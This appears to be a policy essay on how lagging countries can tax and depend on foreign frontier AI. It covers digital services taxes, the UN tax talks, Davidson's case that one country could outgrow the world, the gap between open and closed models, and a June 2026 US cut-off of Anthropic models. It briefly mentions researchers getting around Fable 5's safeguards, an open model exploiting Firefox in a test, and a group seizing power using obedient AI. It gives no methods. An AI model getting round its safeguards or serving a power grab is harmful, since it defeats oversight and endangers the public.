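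These yields might grow with AI, but most of the taxes in the table would have to change first. Euronews (2026) notes that digital services taxes apply mainly to online advertising. They may well cover a chatbot that shows advertisements. A company that charges a bank to use an AI agent is selling neither advertising nor user data, so most of the European taxes would probably not apply to it, though Kenya's levy is broader.

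Enache objects that companies owe these taxes regardless of profit. A 3% tax on revenue takes a fifth of the profit of a company with a 15% margin, and three fifths of the profit of one with a 5% margin. This is a fair complaint from the companies' side, and the problem could be serious for small firms. But taxing revenue also appeals to a lagging country, because frontier developers may have large revenues for years before they report large profits, and a tax on profit would bring in nothing until then.

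Her other objection, that companies pass the tax on to their customers, is more damaging. Apple, Amazon and Google did so with the British tax, and Enache cites research by Langenmayr and Muddasani which found that European consumers bear most of the cost of such taxes. If an AI company did the same in the example above, local firms would bear the 0.12 levy. Their corporate tax would fall by 0.03, so the government would gain only 0.09, all of it from its own economy. A supplier with close competitors, such as open-weight models, would find it harder to pass the tax on.

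### American retaliation

Nearly all the companies that pay digital services taxes are American, and the US government treats the taxes as discrimination. Bunn recounts in *Digital Services Taxes State of Play* that Canada dropped its tax in 2025 after President Trump threatened to call off trade talks. On June 26, 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. The tariff would override existing trade deals.

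Trump might have trouble carrying out this threat. According to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down his country-by-country tariffs in February, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. But he has other tools, including the unfair-trade investigations he used against digital services taxes in his first term. For a country that collects a few million dollars a year from its tax, even a small loss of exports to the United States would cost more than the tax brings in.

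Larger economies have been harder to deter from taxing digital services. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech lobby group that wants these taxes repealed, puts total receipts for Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the UK at $3.6 billion in 2025, up from $3.0 billion the year before (*2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes*, 2026). A Belgian bill would introduce a 3% tax in January 2027, and Poland's digital ministry has also drafted a tax. But Turkey will cut its rate again in January 2027, to 2.5%.

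A tax on AI could draw the same threat. If a lagging country taxed American AI companies, the US government could shut that country's exporters out of a huge market. It can also affect who gets the best models, as the June 2026 licensing order showed.

### The OECD deal and the UN tax convention

A tax that many countries levied under common rules would be harder to punish. Governments have tried to agree on one in two places.

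The older attempt is Pillar One, which more than 140 countries have negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It would let the countries where customers live tax part of the profits of the world's largest multinationals. In return, countries would repeal their digital services taxes. The OECD reported that only one jurisdiction objected to adopting the treaty text in June 2024, but there is still no agreement. At the end of October 2026, the participating countries asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

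The OECD's other project, a global minimum tax on multinationals, is in force in many countries. In January 2026, the participants adopted a package that lets American rules operate alongside it, which reduces American companies' exposure. Even without that package, a country where a company has only customers would gain little, because the minimum tax mostly determines how much a company pays where it has operations or its headquarters.

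Developing countries pushed for talks at the United Nations instead, where they have more votes. Negotiators there are working on a framework convention and two protocols, and the protocol on cross-border services matters most for AI. The July 2026 draft, described in EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), would let the customer's country tax "automated digital services", defined as services delivered over the internet with minimal human involvement by the provider. The draft lists cloud computing as an example, and AI agents fit the definition well.

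The draft leaves the maximum tax rates blank. It also lets a company choose to pay tax on its net profit instead of its revenue. Suppose the AI company in the example makes a 25% profit on its worldwide revenue, so that 1 of the 4 it earns locally is profit. If the customer's country could tax all of that 1 at 25%, it would receive 0.25. The UN's existing model treaty has a formula that gives the customer's country only 30% of such profit to tax, which would bring in 0.075, less than a 3% levy on revenue would raise. The new draft replaces the formula with a "reasonable allocation" of profits, which it doesn't define. Under either method, a developer that made no profit could choose net taxation and owe nothing.

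ICTD's analysis finds another gap in the draft. If a company places a few employees in a country, the country might be able to tax only the income those employees generate, which could be a small part of what the company earns there.

Signing the protocol could cost some poor countries revenue. Its limits would also apply to digital services taxes, so a country with few tax treaties, which can now set any rate, would have to accept a ceiling. In return, the supplier's home country would have to credit the company for the tax it paid abroad, which would give the company less reason to pass the tax on to local customers.

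But the United States has left the talks. The protocol would cover companies resident in the countries that join it, so an American developer selling directly from California would not get that credit. Existing treaties with the United States would not change. The protocol could apply to American AI mainly where a company sells through a subsidiary in a country that has joined.

Negotiators also haven't decided how the protocol will affect treaties between its own members. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions wants clauses that keep signing from locking countries into the existing system. The sixth negotiating session began in Nairobi on November 30, and the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* judged that the latest draft of the convention left several of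 the most important questions open. Negotiators plan three more sessions in 2027 and are due to submit final texts to the General Assembly that September. Ratification would take longer, so no government can count on this revenue soon.

### Competing for data centers

A foreign company that builds a data center in a lagging country has a physical presence there, so the government can tax it. The tax may not raise much revenue, because the company can run the site through a local subsidiary that earns a modest hosting fee while the profit from the model stays with the parent.

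Some governments are giving up even the tax they could collect. The World Bank reports that India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data center operators, and that Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity. India gives up two decades of revenue if a company would have come anyway, but if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere, India loses no tax and gains some construction work and a facility on its territory. Governments seldom know which is true, and each has reason to outbid its neighbors. The World Bank warns of a race to the bottom that would strain budgets already under pressure from debt.

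Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make this race worse. Investors can already move capital more easily than most people can move, which is probably the main reason governments tax income from capital less than income from work. Trammell and Patel think automation would widen the difference in three ways.

Capital would move mostly through new investment, since few owners ship their old machines abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. He leaves his existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, he will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade. If an automated economy lets capital earn 100% a year, this takes at most a year. Faster progress would also make equipment obsolete sooner, leaving less old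 capital to tax. This is already somewhat true of AI chips, since a data center that never gets new ones loses much of its value within years.

Factories also need workers with the right skills, which ties investors to the places where those workers live. Once robots do the work, a factory can go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel add that some capital could eventually operate in international waters or in space, outside every country's jurisdiction.

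They conclude that a tax on capital would need strong international coordination and that automation would make this coordination harder. Today's tax havens have small economies, so larger countries can sanction them with little harm to themselves. If growth came from capital alone, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and no other country could then punish it without seriously harming its own economy.

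This argument is about an economy that doesn't exist yet. Data centers still need a lot of electricity and good connections, and a country that has these when they are scarce elsewhere can charge something for them. It can also tax land and mineral deposits, which can't be moved abroad. But a government can't collect more tax from a resource than the resource earns for its owner, and natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

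The Nairobi talks show that governments are far from limiting tax competition. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page of running updates, reported on December 4 that India wanted to define harmful tax practices as those that distort cross-border taxation or erode another country's tax base. India's own tax holiday arguably fits this definition. Zambia, speaking for the African countries, wanted the convention to require governments to adopt measures against such practices, not just explore them. Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change.

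### Taxing consumers and local users instead

A government can tax its residents' purchases from a foreign AI company even if the company and its data centers are out of reach. The Tax Foundation's economists recommend that governments replace digital services taxes with VAT on digital services. Foreign sellers have to register and charge the VAT rate of the customer's country. Bunn cites Enache's 2024 count of 101 countries that apply VAT or a similar tax to cross-border online sales. EU revenue from such rules grew from €3 billion in 2015 to more than €33 billion in 2024, far more than the revenue from all the digital services taxes in the table above. The United States has less reason to call VAT discriminatory because it applies to local and foreign sellers alike, and the draft UN protocol does not affect it.

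Governments could still collect VAT despite the movement of capital that worries Trammell and Patel, since people who buy something in Ghana pay Ghanaian tax on it wherever the robots are. They note that in a fully automated economy, a flat consumption tax wouldn't discourage saving if the revenue were paid out equally to everyone. It wouldn't stop wealth from concentrating, but that may be a secondary concern for a government that mainly needs money for schools and pensions.

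A government could also tax the local firms that use AI, for example by not letting them deduct payments for foreign AI from their taxable profit. In the first case of the example, local firms would then pay 25% on 10 instead of 6, so the government would get 2.5 instead of 1.5 without collecting anything from the foreign supplier. But AI would cost the firms more, and those that compete with foreign companies might lose business. The poorest countries, where few firms use AI so far, would be discouraging the adoption that the World Bank's hopes for them depend on.

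A lagging country can keep taxing AI as long as the people and firms that use it are in the country and have money. Neither VAT nor a tax on local users recovers anything from a client in London who has replaced his programmers in Bangalore with AI. Programmers who lose their salaries also spend less, so VAT revenue shrinks just when the government needs it to replace income tax. The government can raise the VAT rate, but VAT takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they have. In Kenya, where the government had revenue targets to meet under an IMF program, a 2024 bill to raise taxes on goods such as cooking oil and sanitary pads set off nationwide protests.

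## How far ahead could the AI powers pull?

If foreign AI takes over part of a country's wages and tax revenue, the country falls behind the AI powers, but the gap might then stop growing. In Trammell and Patel's automated economy, a country that starts ten times as rich as another stays ten times as rich. Tom Davidson considers a more extreme possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He asks whether the leading country's share of world output could keep rising until that country produced more than 99%. Such a country could dominate the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

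### Growth that keeps accelerating

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs doesn't change.

Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. Today an economy can't use its profits to make more workers, but it could then use those profits to make more chips and robots. These would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots, so the growth rate would rise over time. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

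He illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is time, and k is how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment, the economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy that is twice as large also grows twice as fast. The table follows two economies that start at 2 and 1 and neither trade with nor copy from each other.

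| k × t | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |

The smaller economy grows the whole time and ends up 82% larger than it began, but it becomes nearly irrelevant. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output at k × t = 0.5, so it can't describe a real economy for long. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of world output. He thinks infrastructure could plausibly double within weeks at the limits of technology.

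### What could hold the leader back

Trade is the first problem for this argument. If the United States and Britain trade a lot, each benefits from the other's growth, and the larger trading bloc, rather than the larger country, grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would grow faster than the United States.

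A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind. Davidson thinks an AI lead could push the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The US share is 25%, too high to rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they could pull ahead as a bloc. It would then matter a lot to Japan or Germany whether they were in it.

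No country is self-sufficient, however. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterward. If output doubled every year or faster, the United States would soon recover from the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to get a deal that preserved its lead.

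This answer depends on the break hurting everyone equally. If the United States produced 70 of the world's 100 units of output and it alone lost two thirds of its output, it would fall to about 23, against 30 for the rest of the world, which could then outgrow it. Chokepoints outside the United States could therefore prevent a break, but only while Americans would take much longer to replace foreign inputs than foreigners would take to replace American ones.

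Davidson takes the spread of technology most seriously, because followers can copy what the leader has to invent. A poor country could copy technology even if its cheap labor no longer attracted factories. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. A single graph in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, showing how performance improved with more computing, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Developers abroad can also train their own models on the outputs of any AI they can buy access to, and they can take robots and chips apart to learn how they work.

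To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. That would lower the country's output now in exchange for a larger share of world output later. The companies would resist, and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. Davidson sees two ways a government might block the sales anyway. A small group could seize power in the United States and use obedient AI to run the government. More likely, the United States and its allies could extend today's export controls on chips to shut authoritarian countries out of advanced AI.

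The last objection Davidson raises is that outgrowing the rest of the world would set a precedent. If countries with 51% of world output can outgrow the other 49%, part of the winning bloc can later do the same to its former partners, and countries that foresee this might not want to start. Davidson doubts that this would stop them, because a bloc may be united by ideology, and if the leader is a single country, its government can keep its regions from breaking away.

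He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort. Even then, the lead might be temporary, since the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. Collecting energy in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that had 90% of world output when it became possible to collect the rest might claim at least 90% of that too.

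### Who keeps the gains from AI

An AI power might develop the technology without keeping most of the income from it. In a 2026 post for Forethought's newsletter, Davidson points out that AI creates economic value only when combined with things like factories, physical labor, expert know-how, supplier relationships and trusted brands. Most of these are outside the United States. The inventors of general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small part of the gains, and several AI companies selling similar products may undercut each other on price. A large part of the gains would then go to people in other countries.

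In the 2025 essay's example, American AI teaches German workers to build robots with existing German machines. Both those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the German manufacturer's business, the manufacturer might keep most of the gains, whereas an AI company with a monopoly could take most of them.

Suppose the AI lets the manufacturer earn an extra €100 million a year and costs the supplier €10 million to run. Competition would push the price toward €10 million and leave the manufacturer with nearly €90 million. A monopolist could charge almost €100 million if the manufacturer had no alternative, but the better the alternative, the less it could charge. If the manufacturer could instead run an open-weight model that added €70 million at the same running cost, it would be €60 million better off without the monopolist. It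 would then pay at most €40 million for the better AI. The monopolist's profit would be at most €30 million, the difference between what the two systems add.

This limit seems to exist today. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. By August, Fireworks, a company that hosts such models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. Some investors fear that cheap open models will destroy the frontier developers' profit margins. That would help lagging countries, which would pay less for AI. But Anthropic's revenue shows that many customers still pay for better models.

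Competition among American developers doesn't help customers the US government bars them from serving. By requiring licenses or taxing exports, the government could capture some of the gains that a monopolist would, unless China sold comparable AI.

Even with low prices, the gains would be uneven. Germany has factories and engineers for AI to work with, while a country whose main asset was cheap labor has much less. Davidson also asks whether American companies could use their profits to buy up most of the world's physical capital, in which case robots in Germany would earn money for Americans.

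Davidson even considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company bought $1 trillion of it and doubled its capital every month, it would own $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally estimated that capital would initially take about a year to double, and he thought this scenario unlikely. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, but governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

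By 2026 he had become more pessimistic about countries as well. He now expects middle powers to fall far behind by default. His plan for them starts with access to frontier AI, because the factories and know-how gain much less without it.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The gains that lagging countries can keep depend on how good the alternatives to frontier AI are. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment call this gap the frontier premium. It is the difference between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. They combine it with the speed of progress at the frontier to get four scenarios. They describe Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap, and the names of the others suggest this arrangement:

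| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If progress is slow and the premium is small, a country can buy or download nearly the best AI and take its time to use it well. If progress is fast and the premium is small, almost everyone can get good AI, but companies and governments that reorganize too slowly lose out to faster ones. If progress is slow and the premium is large, access to the best systems matters more, though being without them does less damage each year.

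Winter-Levy and his coauthors consider Chokepoint World the most dangerous scenario for middle powers. In this scenario, one or a few companies build systems that nobody else can easily copy, and more compute keeps producing large improvements. The developers learn to keep their research secret and to prevent distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs). The United States stays ahead in chips, and its lead over China grows quickly. It then has both a reason and the means to restrict foreign access. Davidson thinks a country would need to block diffusion in a similar way to outgrow the world, but here the government may simply want to keep dangerous cyber and military capabilities from spreading.

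The Carnegie paper acknowledges that the speed of progress and the distance between leader and follower are connected. If compute drives progress, the countries with the most compute both progress faster and get further ahead. The same delay also leaves a follower further behind when progress is fast. Suppose a follower's economy is always where the leader's was three months earlier. If output doubles every 30 years, the leader's economy is less than 1% larger. If output doubles every year, it is 19% larger, and if output doubles every month, it is eight times as large. So even if an open-weight model is always three months behind, its users could end up much further behind than they are now.

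### How large the premium is now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay between closed and open-weight models by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched the score of today's best open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model scored 368.

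Other measures give somewhat longer delays. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI compares models on cybersecurity tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at general capabilities and the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla makes the open-source browser Firefox and campaigns for open technology, so it has a stake in the result.

| What was measured | Date in 2026 | How far open-weight models trailed | Source |
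|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, best open-weight model | December | 93 days | Raschka |
| General benchmarks, best American open-weight model | December | 177 days | Raschka |
| General benchmarks, average gap | September | About 4 months | Mozilla |
| Length of tasks completed | September | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | October | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The cybersecurity gap looks about twice as large as the general one, but some of the difference may come from when each gap was measured. Epoch AI's comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on November 4. Epoch AI scored the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3, at 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores are based on only a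 few tests.

The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, because the gap grows by a day each day until the next open-weight model is released. At launch, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. These few releases do not clearly show the gap growing. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can do has doubled faster than for closed models, every 3.9 months compared with every 5.5 months.

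These delays could still understate the premium for two reasons. As Raschka notes, AI companies may have had private models that reached the same scores earlier. Open-weight models may also do worse at real work than on benchmarks. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. However, the tasks came from only one employer, and Cloutier and colleagues are more impressed by what the best open models can do.

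On the other axis, progress is fast. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The present therefore looks most like Transform or Die, though the premium is moderate rather than negligible. It could become Chokepoint World if extra compute gives its owners an advantage. The amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

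National output shows no sign yet of the growth in Davidson's equation and is far from doubling every couple of years. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He based this on what AI could do at the time, so the estimate may be much too low.

### Does a country need the frontier?

Some analysts think the frontier is the wrong focus for most countries. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treats the adoption of AI as fairly independent of its development. It cites Microsoft's estimates of how many people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, in which the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders and the United States came 24th. Both smaller countries had invested in fast internet and in digital training for students and workers.

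oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian institute for international affairs, reaches a similar conclusion about strategy. The United States and China may be in a race where only first place counts, but other countries can get sufficient AI without building frontier models. Its main reason is that open models keep catching up within months, though it adds that this holds only "for now". Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that a fall in AI company valuations could shift attention to cheaper, "good enough" models and give smaller countries a better chance. For African developers, according to Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, choosing a model is a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

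Widespread use of AI doesn't guarantee large gains. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7% used AI significantly, and 27% didn't use it at all. The firms most often blamed a lack of AI skills. Many of them would benefit more from employees who knew how to use their current model than from a better model.

The Emirates and Singapore show that a country can adopt AI widely without leading in its development, but someone still has to supply the models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) agree that middle powers should compete in adoption rather than development, but they want those countries to adopt frontier AI. They focus on middle powers because, unlike the least developed countries, these have working economies and bureaucracies to transform.

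Leicht explains elsewhere that older models may not be enough where one side's AI competes directly with the other's, as in cyberattack and defense, financial trading and some large-scale services. In these areas, how capable a country's AI needs to be depends on how capable its opponent's is. In 2026, a few American companies got the most capable model two months before anyone else and reportedly used it to strengthen their cyber defenses. Leicht worries that a permanent two-month lead in research, corporate espionage or production would compound.

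He also doubts that the followers can keep up. Training costs are rising, the leaders are raising far more money, and Chinese companies seemed to him to be giving up on open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo have since come out with open weights, so this last concern looks premature, though a lagging country can't make a foreign company publish its next model.

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the idea that frontier models are the source of all value. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she attacks predictions that Europe will be finished within five years without them, and she thinks tying European industry to American AI companies would only deepen its dependence. She and Leicht agree that Europe has valuable industrial data and expertise, but disagree about how much these are worth without the best models.

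How far ahead the AI powers could pull probably depends on what the AI is used for. A math tutor in Ghana that runs on a four-month-old model teaches just as well after a better model comes out in California. But a bank in Accra has to improve its defenses whenever attackers' tools improve. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Attackers can do this without frontier AI, so a bank with the same open model has no advantage over them, and a criminal with a better model is harder to stop.

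An Indian software exporter with a three-month-old model has to compete for the same clients as an American company with the newest one. It can make up for a small difference in quality by charging less. As the newest model's advantage grows, the exporter has to offer a larger discount or find work where its knowledge of the client matters more than the model.

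## What can an AI power do to a country that depends on it?

A country that depends on foreign AI can fall behind because better AI costs too much or arrives too late. The government of an AI power can also hold it back on purpose by deciding which foreigners may use its companies' models.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this kind of power to global networks, which tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs end up with most of the connections. One of its cases is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment messages. A new bank joins SWIFT because other banks already use it, and each new member makes it harder to do without.

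A state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. The "panopticon effect" lets it watch what passes through, as the US Treasury did when it searched SWIFT records for terrorists' money after September 11, 2001. The "chokepoint effect" lets it shut others out, as when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012. Besides authority over the hub, the state needs laws and agencies that allow it to order such monitoring or exclusion.

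Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the hub in frontier AI is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. The US clearly has jurisdiction over the American products, but until June 2026 it was less clear that the US government could or would stop foreigners from using them.

### The cut-off of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public because attackers could use it too. The organizations, called Project Glasswing partners, were to repair their own software first. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea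 among the new countries. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also about to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

On June 9, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards against misuse, went to the public.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models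 off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available, as it told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The letter didn't explain the threat. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had reportedly phoned the Treasury Secretary about it. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the White House had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order did little to stop attackers from finding them.

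Some observers suspected that the controls stemmed instead from the government's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government reportedly had no plans to put the same controls on other models with similar abilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Foreign users could therefore have lost access because of a dispute that had nothing to do with them.

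Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France the following week. President Macron was glad that American officials took the dangers of frontier AI seriously, but he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026). A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners. Tom Tugendhat, a UK member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Macron also led talks about giving allies access through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026).

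On June 26, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of trusted organizations, all of them American. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent.

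| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26 | No customers | Selected US organizations | A small group of partners |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Selected US organizations, with talks about foreign partners | The same small group |

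The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. OpenAI scheduled the general release of GPT-5.6 for July 9, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

### How much the episode proves

The order showed that the US government can withdraw a frontier model from the whole world within hours. Customers who used Fable 5 through a cloud company such as Amazon lost it too, because the order bound the developer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU negotiated with Anthropic for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days, even though it is a US ally. Access later returned for some users, starting with American organizations.

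But the US government doesn't seem to have wanted anything from foreign governments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions for lifting the order, and all of them applied to Anthropic, which had to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States closed a chokepoint but did not use it to coerce anyone abroad. Andrea Renda, a researcher at a Brussels think tank, nevertheless told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States uses AI as a weapon against its allies.

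An earlier and much smaller case looks more like coercion. In 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Khan then reportedly lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it never stopped serving the court itself. The sanctions targeted one official, and the US government openly objected to what his court had done. In June 2026, far more people lost a service, but no foreign government could have restored it by changing a policy.

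The episode is also weak evidence of what a cut-off would do to a country that relied heavily on foreign AI, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Some businesses that had built it into their work had to stop mid-task, but they could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or to another company's model. A country whose tax office, hospitals and banks had run on one model for years would have a much harder time, particularly if the order also covered older models.

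A future order could also target foreigners more precisely. Americans lost Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, and their complaints gave the government a reason to settle quickly. Lawyers now advise companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Once AI companies can check nationality, Washington could cut off one country without inconveniencing American voters. That would make the threat easier to carry out and therefore more credible.

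### Whether American law allows it

The Commerce Department cited two legal provisions for its order. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that matter to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order went much further, covering every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

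Using a model may also not count as an export. The user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but the model never leaves the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as a service that export controls don't cover. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before the department lifted the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

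Lagging countries shouldn't rely on this weakness. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, and if it becomes law, the next order will be harder to challenge. The Biden administration also tried to ration frontier AI among foreigners. In January 2025, it issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, countries under arms embargoes got almost nothing, and the rest faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

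### Watching

A government can learn a lot from a hub without cutting anyone off. The contracts, medical records and unpublished plans that people paste into AI models pass through the supplier's servers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks on its safeguards. It also agreed to report malicious activity to the US government as a condition of getting its models back.

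These are sensible precautions against hackers, and they don't show that American officials read what a foreign ministry types into Claude. But a foreign government has to trust both the company and Washington that this isn't happening. It could protect its data by running an open-weight model on its own machines, which is a reason to do so even if it has no fear of losing access to better models.

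### The company's power and the government's

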